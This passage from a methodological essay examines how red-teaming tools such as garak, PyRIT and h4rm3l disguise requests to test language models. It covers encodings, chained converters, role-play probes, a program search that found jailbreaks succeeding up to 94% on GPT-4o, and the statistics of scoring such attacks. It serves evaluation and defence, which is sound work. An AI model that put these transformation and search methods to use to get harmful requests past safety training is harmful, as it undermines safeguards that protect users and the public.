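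The figure of 63 also overstates the number of distinct ways to ask. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by a chosen number of places, so CaesarConverter with a shift of 13 does the same as ROT13Converter. SelectiveTextConverter applies another converter to part of a prompt. Others, such as MaliciousQuestionGeneratorConverter, write new requests and so don't meet the definition of a transformation. garak has similar cases. For example, its quoted-printable encoding leaves plain English letters unchanged, so the encoded text is usually identical to the original.

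### How many variants does a run actually send?

For garak, the number of replies that a probe collects is roughly

$$N = P \times V \times G$$

where *P* is the number of prompts in the probe, *V* is the number of variants that the buffs return for each prompt (1 if no buff is on), and *G* is the number of times garak sends each string.

In the core configuration of May 2026, garak has no buffs switched on and sends each string five times. It also sets a soft cap of 256 prompts, but only for probes that scale their number of prompts automatically. A probe at that cap collects 256 × 5 = 1,280 replies. Zhou and colleagues collected a similar number, 1,850, from each model in their main test, but they varied the form of each request, whereas garak repeats identical strings.

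The cap can discard most of the prompts a probe can make. Suppose an encoding probe has 100 payloads, four versions of its encoding and ten ways of asking the model to decode the result. It could make 4,000 prompts, and a cap of 256 would keep 6.4% of them. A separate setting, buff_max, can limit how many variants a buff returns, but it is unset by default. garak's default setting also displays a caution that the run may not be very thorough.

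When a buff is on, garak by default sends only the altered prompt, not the original. A tester who turns on the Base64 buff will learn how often the model fails on Base64, but not whether the same requests also fail in plain English, and so can't tell whether the encoding made a difference. The setting buffs_include_original_prompt makes garak send the original as well. PyRIT has an encoding scenario, a ready-made test that mimics garak's encoding probes, which includes a baseline unless the tester turns it off, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.scenario.garak.Encoding*.

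Testers also choose which probes run. A default scan runs only the active probes, though garak's *Getting Started* describes it as running all of them. According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, developers should decide whether each new probe belongs in default scans, and four of the encoding probes, including quoted-printable, are inactive. Testers can narrow the selection further by tier, a ranking in which a lower number means higher priority. In a scan limited to tier 1, the only active encoding probes are those for Base64, an old e-mail format called uuencode, and text hidden in invisible Unicode characters, which leaves out ROT13, Morse and Braille.

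Random transformations make prompts differ between runs with the same settings. garak's Leetspeak probe replaces each eligible letter with a similar-looking digit or symbol with a probability of 0.6. A tester can set a random seed, but garak leaves it empty by default. A small change in a model's score between two scans may therefore come partly from differences in the prompts.

In PyRIT the tester sets nearly all the numbers. Microsoft's example with the tree request uses two of the 82 converters in the catalogue and sends one prompt. Applying each of the 63 text converters once to the 370 requests of the five-form study would give 23,310 prompts, before anyone combined two converters. PyRIT does not send these prompts automatically. Its scenarios automate part of the work, but the one in Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* takes its seeds from a dataset configuration, and any limit on the number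 of seeds there reduces the number of prompts sent. An evaluator who writes "we tested the model with PyRIT" has therefore told readers almost nothing about coverage. Readers need to know the seeds, the order of the converters in each chain, the settings, the number of strings sent and the number of replies to each.

### What garak's intents change

garak has developed quickly in 2026. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* dates versions 0.15.0, 0.16.0 and 0.17.0 to May, August and September. In May, the command line of garak had separate options for choosing probes, tags and buffs. The October reference, for a pre-release of version 0.17.2, marks those options as deprecated and replaces them with a single option, --spec. Buffs are still off by default in garak after this change.

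The new option can also select intents. In garak, an intent is a behaviour that a test tries to elicit, such as giving out product keys for software. Most probes tie a technique to one intent. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a newer kind of probe, the IntentProbe, which applies one technique to any number of intents that the tester chooses at run time. One IntentProbe wraps requests in a role-play about a grandmother, and the tester can use it to test for product keys, hate speech or a whole category of illegal acts.

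garak arranges its intents in a tree with four main branches, called Chat, Tasks, Meta and Safety. Choosing a category selects everything below it, so the code for illegal behaviour covers five narrower intents. If the tester names no intent, garak uses the entire Safety branch, as garak's *run.spec selection grammar* specifies. The report then contains a matrix with techniques along one side and intents along the other, showing how the model did at each crossing. Derczynski and colleagues had already imagined such a grid in 2024 as a way of seeing where a model is most likely to fail.

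garak now has intent versions of most of its encoding probes. The intent versions encode an instruction and check whether the model acts on it, so a tester can put a request for malware in Morse code.

Context-aware scanning also introduces a baseline, which garak calls the model's policy. Testers need to know whether the model shows a behaviour without any attack technique before they can tell whether an attack makes a difference. If it does, they can't attribute the failure to the role-play or the encoding. A buff that drops the original prompt removes this same comparison.

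The improvement is partial so far. garak's developers describe context-aware scanning as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026, and they don't yet have tests for every behaviour in the tree. The intent versions of the encoding probes are inactive by default, so a tester has to select them by name. More fundamentally, combining techniques with intents adds disguises and topics but not ordinary ways of phrasing a request. An IntentProbe builds its prompts from short commands, called stubs, that garak stores for each intent, and the stub stays the same inside each disguise.

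### What the tools are for

Derczynski and colleagues designed garak for exploration and discovery, and they call it "pointless" to treat its results as a benchmark, partly because testers configure each run for their own system, so results should differ between runs. Another reason is that a fixed set of prompts loses value as developers train their models against it, which can raise scores without making the models safer in general. Derczynski and colleagues also concede that probes with a set plan cover only a limited part of the possible inputs, and that garak's probes were all in English in 2024.

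To help with the coverage problem, garak includes an adaptive probe, which writes each new prompt in response to the target model's last reply. The first version used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained on conversations in which people had got a chatbot to fail. In the developers' 2024 test, its conversations drew toxic replies at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, both long out of date. garak can also save the conversations that succeed and use them to train later versions of the probe's model. This makes the probe better at finding failures but steers its prompts towards what has worked before, so their failure rate doesn't estimate how often a target fails on ordinary requests. garak's current description still states a focus on ways of making a system fail.

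PyRIT grew out of the work of Microsoft's red team, whose members attack a particular product to find its weaknesses. Its design suits an attacker with one objective, who wants many tools to combine freely and can stop after the first success. Microsoft therefore presents converters as one part of a pipeline that the user assembles.

Several other tools offer similar components. Promptfoo's *Other Encodings* describes a collection of camelCase, Morse code, Pig Latin and emoji encodings that a tester can apply by adding one line to a configuration file. Giskard's announcement, *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic multi-turn red teaming*, describes a scanner that holds conversations with an AI agent and adapts its attacks to the agent's description, tools and documents. Augustus, a scanner written in Go, runs as a single executable file and combines encodings with known jailbreaks and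 multi-turn attacks.

The garak and PyRIT developers do not claim to draw a representative sample of the ways people might put a request. They add a technique because someone has shown, or suspects, that it can break a model. That is a sensible rule for a collection of attacks, but it leaves out ordinary variation, such as a tired user's clumsy sentence, even though it includes Morse code. The catalogues also contain no information on how often real users send each form, so an evaluator who averages over the converters gives each one the same weight regardless of how common it is.

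## What does combining transformations add, and what does h4rm3l's search show?

PyRIT's converters can be stacked in far more ways than there are converters, but most of the extra strings are duplicates, gibberish or requests for something else. Stacking therefore adds fewer new surface forms than the number of combinations suggests. So h4rm3l searches for the small fraction of combinations that make a particular model fail. In 2024 it found many of them, though its scores are easy to mistake for failure rates.

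### Transformations as functions

The output of one transformation can be the input of the next. Applying *f* and then *g* to a request *x* gives *g(f(x))*, a composition also written (*g* ∘ *f*)(*x*).

The simplest transformation is the identity, which returns its input unchanged and so provides the baseline.

As in the PyRIT example, the order of transformations usually matters. ROT13 turns "Tell me how to cut down a tree" into "Gryy zr ubj gb phg qbja n gerr". If Base64 comes second, decoding it returns the ROT13 text. If Base64 comes first, ROT13 replaces letters inside the Base64 text, and an ordinary Base64 decoder returns nonsense.

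An inverse is a transformation that undoes another. ROT13 is its own inverse, because two shifts of 13 places go once round the 26 letters and restore the text. To undo a chain, a reader has to undo its steps in reverse order:

$$(g \circ f)^{-1} = f^{-1} \circ g^{-1}$$

If every step has an inverse, the whole request is still in the string, though a model may not be able to recover it. Some steps, such as keeping only the first letter of each word, have no inverse, and no later step can restore what they remove.

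Many transformations also lengthen the text. Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters, so each round adds about a third to the length. The tree request has 30 characters, which become 40 after one round of Base64, 56 after two, 76 after three and 600 after ten. Microsoft's binary converter turns the same request into 509 characters in one step. The longer strings cost more to send but encode the same request.

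### Counting the chains

If a chain of PyRIT's 63 text converters can have one, two or three steps and can use a converter more than once, the number of ordered chains is

$$63 + 63^2 + 63^3 = 63 + 3{,}969 + 250{,}047 = 254{,}079$$

Applying them all to the 370 requests of the five-form study would produce about 94 million prompts. Answering them would take a single model three years at one reply per second. Allowing a fourth step would add almost 16 million chains. These figures are based on only one setting per converter, although some converters have dozens.

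Much of this total is duplication. Applying ROT13 twice gives the original request. Caesar ciphers with shifts of 5 and 8 combine to make a shift of 13, which is ROT13. A chain of Caesar ciphers of any length can produce only 26 different strings. Randomly capitalizing letters before converting the text to Morse code changes nothing, because Morse has no capitals.

The same problem arises when researchers build harmless exercises from chained string functions. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) started with an existing library and removed functions that duplicated another function or left most inputs unchanged, leaving 21. It then kept a chain only if every function in it changed the final answer and no intermediate string was empty or longer than 96 characters. An evaluator could filter prompts similarly, and should at least report the number of distinct strings rather than the number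 of chains.

Other chains produce distinct strings that a model can't follow. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes a test of a model trained to predict the results of running programs. The model handled 15 harmless string functions well one at a time, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors at each step were independent, accuracy would be about 91% for chains of two functions and 79% for chains of five. The actual figures were 75% and 25%. The model made no errors on chains of five functions that worked on numbers, lists and other non-string data. The test covered one specialised model applying functions, not a chatbot decoding a disguised request, and stronger models may do better. Still, the result suggests that a model's accuracy on single transformations doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on chains.

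Such confusion can look like good behaviour in a safety test. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sent 300 harmful requests to five small open models in seven forms, including a hybrid that mixed several changes. Harmful replies fell from 22.9% for plain text to 2.4% for the hybrid, while replies that misunderstood the request rose from 0.3% to 34.5%. Of the 343 harmful replies to plain text, 235 became misunderstandings in hybrid form and only 65 became safe replies. A simpler form with look-alike digits and emojis gave almost the same results as the hybrid (2.4% harmful and 36.5% misunderstood), so the extra mixing added little. Maddula warns that the judge may have overcounted misunderstandings.

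Chaining transformations can also change what the request asks for. In the five-form study, most kinds of variant kept the original intent about 93% of the time. If three chained rewordings each kept it at that rate independently, only about 80% of the results would still ask for the same thing.

### What happens when nobody selects the pairs

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choio and colleagues (2026) tested every ordered pair of 12 transformations, so the pairs were not chosen for their success. They used a language model to apply each transformation to 520 harmful requests, then sent the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model, all of which are now old.

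A pair counted as successful if both transformations left recognisable traces in the prompt and the pair drew harmful replies more often than either transformation alone. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs succeeded, and none succeeded on all three models.

Many pairs failed because one transformation removed the other. For the DeepSeek model, the median pair preserved both transformations in 134 of the 520 prompts. Pairs that began by scrambling characters or applying a cipher were especially likely to lose a transformation, while changes to the content of the request combined more easily. Other pairs beat their weaker transformation only because the stronger one worked well by itself, and these pairs did worse than the stronger one alone.

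The figure of 5% to 14% depends on how the researchers counted. They excluded the half of the pairs that preserved both transformations least often, and among the remaining pairs, the share that beat both their members was roughly twice as high. But they counted any improvement, however small, and a pair that was only as effective as each of its members would still beat both by chance about a third of the time. They also computed each pair's rate only on prompts in which both transformations survived, but used all 520 prompts for single transformations, and the surviving prompts may have been easier or harder than the rest. Bugnot and colleagues therefore give good evidence that combining transformations rarely helps, but weaker evidence about which combinations do.

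### The h4rm3l language

If most chains add nothing, a tester looking for failures has to find the exceptions. Doumbouya and colleagues first designed a language in which a computer could write and vary chains.

h4rm3l is a domain-specific language, meaning a small programming language for one kind of task, and it is embedded in Python. Each program is a Python expression that combines primitives from a library. A primitive is a ready-made transformation with adjustable settings, such as an encoding, a translation into a chosen language or a rewrite by another language model. Users can add their own.

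Two of the primitives are generic. One adds fixed text before or after the request, and the other runs any Python function that takes and returns a string. With these two, h4rm3l can in principle express any transformation a computer can carry out.

The same program can transform the tree request or any other, so testers can run it on a new list of requests or a new model and compare the results. The notation also records the order and settings of the steps. Because a program can contain arbitrary Python code, Doumbouya and colleagues advise running h4rm3l in an isolated environment.

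### How the search works

The search starts with a pool of example programs, many of them versions of published attacks, and repeats a short cycle:

1. A selection rule picks 15 examples from the pool.
2. A language model reads them and proposes 20 new programs.
3. The system discards programs that don't run and tries each of the others on five harmful requests, drawn at random from AdvBench.
4. A judge decides which replies are harmful, and the share of harmful replies becomes the program's score.
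5. Programs that score above the pool's average join the pool.

The selection rule has to use the scores from earlier in the search but still show the language model a variety of programs, because showing it only the best ones would produce close copies. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts.

In the rule that worked best, each example receives a random weight, and examples with larger weights are more likely to be picked:

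$$w \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\lambda t s,\; \lambda t (1-s)\big)$$

Here *s* is the example's score, *t* is the number of the current cycle, and *λ* is a constant that the researchers set. The Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1. With these settings its mean is *s*, and its variance is

$$\frac{s(1-s)}{\lambda t + 1}$$

which shrinks as *t* grows. For a program with a score of 0.6, the weight typically lies about 0.35 from its mean when *λt* is 1, but only about 0.07 away when *λt* is 50. Weak programs therefore often receive large weights at the start, and the language model sees a varied set of examples. Later the weights stay close to the scores. A larger *λ* brings this change forward.

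In a standard bandit method, the spread for an option narrows as the gambler plays it more often and learns more about it. In h4rm3l, the spread narrows with every cycle, even though the score still rests on the same five requests. A mediocre program that happens to succeed on all five keeps its perfect score for the rest of the search.

Doumbouya and colleagues compared this rule with two others on GPT-4o. One picked examples at random, and the other rewarded an example when the programs that the language model proposed after seeing it succeeded. The rule based on an example's own score was the most efficient, and by the tenth cycle its 20 best programs had an average score above 80%. Those ten cycles used at most 1,000 replies from GPT-4o, not counting the calls needed to write and judge the programs. On Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, reaching the same average took more than 60 cycles.

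### What the search found in 2024

The search produced 15,891 programs, of which 2,656 scored 40% or more. It targeted six models that have all since been superseded, so the results don't describe current systems.

For a more careful comparison, the researchers tested 83 transformations on 50 requests each. The transformations were the identity, 22 existing attacks, and the ten best new programs for each of the six models.

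| Model | Highest success rate on 50 requests (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44 |

The figures for the two Claude models are not comparable with the others, because Anthropic noticed the repeated harmful output and added safety filters to the researchers' account before the comparison. Some programs had a 100% success rate on a handful of requests during the search, but the best result for Claude 3 Sonnet afterwards was 44%. The filters probably explain part of that drop and lucky early scores another part, but the published figures don't separate the two.

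Programs tuned to one model seldom worked as well on another. They carried over somewhat between OpenAI's models and between Anthropic's, but the ten best programs for Llama 3 70B did not carry over to Llama 3 8B. The exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which were vulnerable to the best programs for all six models. Luck during the search can't explain much of this pattern, because the researchers measured it afterwards on a new sample of requests.

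Weak transfer matters to anyone who reuses a published collection of attacks, because a new model may resist programs tuned to earlier models and still be vulnerable to ones tuned to it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat attacks built on the model under test and attacks carried over from another model as different conditions, and they recommend stating which applies.

The library of primitives also made a large difference. When the search could use only the two generic primitives, the 20 best programs for GPT-4o averaged less than 70% even after 80 cycles. The generic primitives can express everything the others can, but the search did better with building blocks that people had already designed. It produced programs using Morse code, Pig Latin and ROT13, none of which appeared in the starting examples, but Doumbouya and colleagues think that other encodings in those examples, such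 as Base64, probably prompted them. A search of this kind is therefore likely to stay close to known attacks, and its failure to find something is weak evidence about more distant surface forms.

### How selection inflates the scores

Five requests are a very small sample. Suppose a program has a true success rate of 10%. The chance that it succeeds on at least two of five requests, and so scores 40% or more, is

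$$1 - 0.9^5 - 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.08$$

An 8% chance is small for one program, but the search tried thousands. The table shows how often programs of different quality would reach 40% on five requests and on 50.

| True success rate | Chance of scoring at least 2 of 5 | Chance of scoring at least 20 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | Under 0.001% |
| 20% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 47% | 8% |
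| 40% | 66% | 55% |
| 60% | 91% | 99.9% |

The count alone is no evidence that the 2,656 programs in the published collection had a true rate of 40%. If all 15,891 programs had a true rate of 15%, about 2,600 would still score 40% or more by luck. The true rates can't all have been that low, because several programs did very well on 50 requests.

The averages for the top 20 programs probably come from the five-request scores, and if so, they have the same weakness. Ten cycles produce up to 200 programs. If each had a true rate of 40%, the best 20 would still average about 79% on those scores. Because the same inflation affects all the selection rules, their ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

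Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains it for experiments in which a company tries several options and adopts the one with the best result. The winner is usually both good and lucky, so its measured result overstates how well it will do next time. The overstatement grows with the number of options and the noise in each measurement.

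The usual remedy is to choose programs with one set of data and measure them with another, and the 50-request comparison does roughly this. A program chosen through luck on five requests is far less likely to do well by luck on 50. In the table, a program with a true rate of 20% has about one chance in four of passing the first test but one in a thousand of passing the second. Both samples came from AdvBench, so they could overlap, and the results don't show how well the programs work on other kinds of requests.

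Picking the highest of the new scores, as in the table of models above, brings back some inflation. If ten programs all had a true rate of 80%, the best of them would score about 88% on 50 requests each. On five requests each, at least one would almost always score 100%. GPT-4o's 94% is also subject to ordinary sampling error, since 47 successes in 50 trials give a 95% confidence interval from about 84% to 98%, before any correction for picking the highest score.

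An evaluator could test the winner on a third set of requests, or correct for the selection mathematically. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents a method that gives valid confidence intervals for a winner, or for several top candidates, even when the candidates' results depend on one another. This would suit programs that researchers test on the same requests. No correction is best in every case. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed greatly, and methods that split the data did best when the options were similar. Uncorrected scores also worked well for deciding which option to adopt. h4rm3l's five-request scores can likewise be a reasonable guide to which programs to test again, even though they are a bad estimate of how often those programs work.

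### Longer chains and diversity

Across 10,460 of the programs, the average success rate rose with the number of primitives. Doumbouya and colleagues take this as evidence that combining attacks makes them stronger.

In the search, however, the language model wrote new programs after seeing examples that had already done well, so a long program in the collection is usually based on successful ones. If programs also grew longer as the search went on, the long ones would come mostly from later cycles, when the examples were better, and would tend to succeed more even if their length contributed nothing. A researcher could check whether length itself helps by removing one primitive at a time from successful long programs and testing every version on the same new requests.

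Bugnot and colleagues' results suggest that selection accounts for much of the pattern, since most of their unselected pairs did no better than the stronger transformation alone. The two studies are consistent, because a search can find and build on useful combinations even when they are a small share of the total. An evaluator who adds more converters to a PyRIT stack without searching for useful combinations probably won't get the same benefit.

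The evidence that the programs are diverse is also indirect. Doumbouya and colleagues used CodeBERT, a model that represents code as lists of numbers, and plotted the programs so that similar ones lie close together. They found many separate clusters, and large differences in success between programs in the same cluster.

The map compares the programs' code, not the prompts they produce. A Caesar cipher with a shift of 13 and a ROT13 primitive look different as code but produce identical prompts. Changing one setting from French to Zulu barely alters the code but replaces every word of the prompt. The union rate would rise if different programs made the model fail on different requests, but the map doesn't show whether they do. A table of which requests the model failed on under each program would be more useful to an evaluator.

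### Searching is not sampling

A search like h4rm3l's is well suited to benchmarks of things a model should never do, because it can prove that failures exist and find rare ones that a random sample of the same size would almost certainly miss.

About 17% of h4rm3l's programs scored 40% or more. That share depends on the starting examples, the library, the selection rule and the number of cycles as well as on the models, so it is not the models' failure rate. A longer search would probably raise it even if the models stayed the same. The success rate of a single program on new requests is a proper estimate of a model's failure rate, but only for requests that someone puts through that program.

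The same applies to garak's adaptive probe and to research systems such as GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming, which also concentrate on whatever has worked so far. A search also favours any program the judge scores as a success, even when that score is wrong.

To estimate that rate, an evaluator has to choose prompts by a rule that doesn't depend on whether they succeed. Even with 94 million prompts, a random sample of 1,000 would give the failure rate to within about three percentage points. Zhou and colleagues used a simpler method, preparing their five forms in advance.

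The result for random chains also depends on the number of tries. In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) found that single randomly drawn chains seldom succeeded on five models from that year, but with 25 chains per request, between 84% and 91% of requests drew at least one harmful reply. If each chain had an 8% chance of success on every request, 25 chains would draw at least one harmful reply for about 88% of requests.

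Choosing the population is harder than sampling from it. If every chain counts equally, the sample will be mostly three-step chains that few people would send and that many models can't read. Its failure rate could be very low even if the model often fails on ordinary rewordings. If none of the 1,000 prompts drew a harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 280,000 of the 94 million prompts. A search might find one of them quickly, but a search that found none wouldn't provide a comparable bound, because it didn't draw its prompts at random.

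## How well do the tools sample rewordings and languages?

Rewordings and translations are the variants that matter most for everyday use, because ordinary users are more likely to rephrase a request or write it in their own language than to put it in Morse code. garak and PyRIT can produce both, but the rewordings are mostly tidy English sentences that differ little from one another. For translations, a translation engine largely determines which languages a test includes and how the prompts in them sound.

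### How a paraphrasing model picks its words

Each of garak's two paraphrasing buffs runs a small model trained to reword English text. The Fast buff uses a version of Google's T5, and the other uses a version of Google's Pegasus.

Such a model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. To turn these probabilities into sentences, software often uses beam search. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished sentences, extends each one, and retains those with the highest score:

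$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here *x* is the original request, *y_t* is the token at position *t* of the rewording, and *y_{<t}* is everything before it.

Suppose the search keeps the two most probable unfinished sentences at each step, and the model gives "How" a 50% chance of coming first, "Can" 30% and "What" 20%. The search keeps "How" and "Can". If "do" has a 60% chance of following "How" and "can" has 40%, while "you" has a 60% chance of following "Can" and "I" has 40%, then "How do" has a probability of 30%, "How can" 20%, "Can you" 18% and "Can I" 12%. The search keeps "How do" and "How can", so every variant it produces will begin with "How".

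garak uses a modified method, group beam search, for the T5 model. The search runs in several groups, and a group loses points for choosing a token that an earlier group has already chosen at the same position. The example code in Humarin's *chatgpt_paraphraser_on_T5_base*, the description of the model that garak's buff is based on, uses five groups of one sentence each and a penalty of 3. Because the scores are logarithms, this penalty divides a token's probability by e³, or about 20. Once a group has begun with "How", the 50% counts as only 2.5% for the next group, which begins with "Can". The third group begins with "What". The fourth has no fresh opening left and goes back to "How".

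Another way to get variety is to pick each token at random according to its probability. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 1.5, the 50%, 30% and 20% in the example become about 44%, 32% and 24%. A higher temperature therefore produces rarer words and more mistakes.

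garak sets a temperature of 1.5 for Pegasus, the same value as in the example code by Rajauria, in *pegasus_paraphrase*. But that code uses beam search and never switches on random choice. The Hugging Face software that runs the model normally applies temperature only to random choices, so the setting probably has no effect there, or in garak if garak calls the model in the same way. An evaluator who reads "temperature 1.5" shouldn't assume that the variants are adventurous.

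PyRIT's converters for variation, tone and tense instead use a general language model, which can phrase a request in far more ways than either small paraphraser but also tends to favor certain phrasings.

### How different are the variants?

Rajauria demonstrates the Pegasus model on a harmless sentence: "The ultimate test of your knowledge is your capacity to convey it to another." The model returns ten variants with only three different openings. Five begin "Your capacity to convey your knowledge", three begin "The test of your knowledge is", and two begin "The ability to convey your knowledge is". The variants contain 125 words in total, but only eight different words that weren't in the original sentence.

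Humarin's T5 model does better on the question "What are the best places to see in New York?" Its five variants have four different openings and 20 new words. A simple measure of diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number. For the first five variants from each model, this ratio is 15 out of 61 for Pegasus and 29 out of 47 for T5. The developers chose these single examples, and a question about sightseeing may be easier to vary than an aphorism, so they don't establish which model is better in general. An evaluator can calculate the same ratio for a real set of prompts.

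Even the more varied set has a uniform style. All five New York variants are complete, correctly spelled questions of 8 to 12 words. Humarin trained the model on ChatGPT's paraphrases of Quora questions, texts from a reading-comprehension dataset and CNN news stories, so it learned to reword text as ChatGPT does. A test that uses it partly measures how a language model responds to another language model's style.

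PyRIT's catalogue has a similar but less obvious weakness. Microsoft builds several of the rewording converters on one general class, which passes the request and a set of instructions to a language model the tester chooses. Testers can set a default model for all of them. One model may therefore write all the prompts in a run that uses a persuasion converter, a tense converter and a scientific-style converter, even though these may seem to be three independent sources of wording.

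Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information similar observations add. If *n* variants of a request have outcomes with an average correlation of *ρ*, they tell the tester as much about the average failure rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent variants would. Ten variants with a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.4. Producing more of them hardly helps, because the figure can't exceed 1/*ρ*, which is also about 1.4. If a second engine's variants have a lower correlation with the first engine's, adding a few of those is worth more than adding a hundred from the same source.

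### Ways a rewording can go wrong

Paraphrasers often change the meaning slightly. Nine of the ten Pegasus variants drop "to another", so a statement about explaining things to other people becomes one about expressing knowledge in general. Humarin's second example is a sentence about *Mutter*, an album that the band Rammstein recorded in France and mixed in Stockholm in October. One of the five variants omits Stockholm and puts the mixing "between October and September". Two others replace the band with a man recording "his album". The last two are the same accurate sentence, but one has a stray "It" at the end, so the five variants yield only one usable rewording.

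Small changes like these matter in a safety test because a single detail can make a request harmful. "How do I cut down my neighbour's tree without him noticing?" is no longer a request for help with wrongdoing if it is reworded as "How do I cut down a tree?"

Changing the grammar can have the same effect. Putting "Tell me how to cut down a tree" into the past tense might give "How did people cut down trees?", which a historian could answer without giving usable instructions. Whether this counts as the same request depends on what the evaluator is testing for, and can't be determined from the converter's name.

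A safety-trained paraphraser also biases the sample if it refuses to reword the worst requests. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 100 requests, and the paraphraser refuses 20 of the 100, including 6 of those 10. If rewording doesn't change the results for the other 80, the measured failure rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%, half the true rate of 10%. Zhou and colleagues avoided such refusals by using translation software.

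The error is worse if the software treats the refusal as the new wording. The model under test then receives something like "I'm sorry, but I can't rewrite that." It replies politely, and the judge marks the reply as safe. An evaluator can detect this by searching the converted prompts for refusals before looking at any replies.

The small paraphrasers handle long prompts badly. Rajauria's code cuts the input to the Pegasus model at 60 tokens, about 45 English words, and limits the output to the same length. garak also uses a maximum length of 60 for this model. If someone describes their garden for a hundred words and then asks how to fell a tree, the paraphraser never receives the question. Humarin's limit is 128 tokens, which is still shorter than many role-play prompts. Both developers demonstrate their models on single sentences, so the models probably don't handle code, lists or tables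 reliably. A garak buff receives all the prompts from a probe, so turning on a paraphraser for a whole scan can damage the long prompts while working well on the short ones.

### What the checks cost

Back-translation avoids refusals. Derczynski and colleagues listed it among garak's buffs in 2024, but it isn't one of the six that garak documents now. In the five-form study, the program back-translated through Japanese first, and if the result was unsuitable, it tried Finnish, Arabic, Korean, Turkish, Hungarian and Vietnamese in turn. These languages differ greatly from English in structure, so translating through them changes the wording more than translating through Dutch would.

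Each attempt takes two translations, so the 370 requests needed at least 740 calls to the translation service and could have needed up to 5,180. A larger problem is that distant languages don't mark everything that English does. Finnish has one word for "he" and "she", so "Tell her how to cut down a tree" may come back as "Tell him". Japanese nouns usually don't show whether there is one tree or several. Back-translation also tends to replace slang and spelling mistakes with standard English, so it is a poor source of informal wording.

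A similarity band, such as the range from 0.30 to 0.88 in the five-form study, is a cheap way to filter the results. The study calculated the scores with a standard Python function, which finds matching stretches of text, doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two sentences. The function gives these scores for variants of "Tell me how to cut down a tree":

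| Variant | Score | In the band? | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the right way to fell a tree? | 0.51 | Yes | Yes |
| Was the tree hard to cut down? | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| Tel me how to cutt down a treee | 0.95 | No | Yes |

The sentence with a different meaning falls within the band and scores higher than the real paraphrase. The misspelled request falls outside the band, although a person might well type it. A band can remove near-copies from a set of paraphrases, as Zhou and colleagues intended, but it can't confirm that two sentences mean the same thing.

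That requires an intent check, in which a person or a language model compares each variant with its seed. At 20 seconds per variant, a person would need more than eight hours to check the 1,480 variants in the five-form study, and would have to read Chinese. A language model is faster, but according to Zhou and colleagues there is no standard benchmark for whether reformulated harmful requests keep their intent, so evaluators can't look up how accurate a particular checker is.

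Even an imperfect check can help a lot. Suppose 900 of 1,000 variants are faithful, and the checker catches 80% of the unfaithful ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the faithful ones. It keeps 855 faithful variants and 20 unfaithful ones, which reduces the unfaithful share from 10% to about 2%. The 45 faithful variants it rejects are likely to be the odd ones, with heavy slang or an indirect way of asking, because their intent is hardest for a checker to recognise. A strict check can therefore make a set of prompts more accurate but less varied. Evaluators should keep the rejected variants and have a person read a sample of them.

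Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier studies reported high success rates for translated attacks partly because they didn't check whether the translated requests kept their original intent. Skipping this check could raise or lower the reported rate. A request that has lost its harmful part usually gets a harmless answer, which lowers the rate if the judge compares the answer with the original request. Such an answer raises the rate only if the judge counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, or compares the answer with the altered request.

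### Compared with how people write

The engines also tidy up their input. In Microsoft's example, VariationConverter turns the tree request, written in lower case with no full stop, into a polite question with a capital letter and a question mark. A hurried user might type "best way 2 cut down tree", and someone else might write three paragraphs about a storm, a fence and a dispute over who pays. Neither small paraphraser is likely to produce messages like these, and a general language model probably won't unless a tester asks for them.

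PyRIT has one converter for regional English, ColloquialWordswapConverter. According to Microsoft, it replaces words with local alternatives from lists for Singapore, the Philippines and India, and uses the Singaporean list by default. Testers can supply their own list. The converter can pick the first alternative each time, which makes the test repeatable, or choose at random.

Dialects differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. Speakers of colloquial Singapore English often leave out articles and end a sentence with a particle, as in "This tree how to cut ah?" Swapping words in a standard English sentence keeps its word order and articles. The result may resemble an outsider's imitation of the dialect, and a model could respond to it differently than it does to real speakers.

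Most of the other style converters in PyRIT suit an attacker better than someone studying ordinary users. PersuasionConverter offers five persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority and to evidence. ScientificTranslationConverter rewrites a request in academic or technical language. People do write in these styles, but few use them to ask a chatbot for something. Another converter swaps characters within words, by default in a fifth of the words. Real misspellings are less random, because people hit neighbouring keys or spell a word as it sounds.

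A tester can give PyRIT's general converter custom instructions, such as "a short message from a teenager who types carelessly". This would add variety, but the results would reflect the language model's idea of a careless teenager. The tester can check how good the imitation is against a sample of real messages, comparing message length and the shares of messages that have no punctuation, contain a spelling mistake or aren't in English. If messages under five words are common in the population and the generated set has none, the set doesn't represent that population.

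### Which languages get tested

garak's buff for low-resource languages relies on DeepL, so it can cover only languages that DeepL supports. The buff's reference page doesn't list the languages it uses, so readers of a report that names only the buff can't tell which languages the test included.

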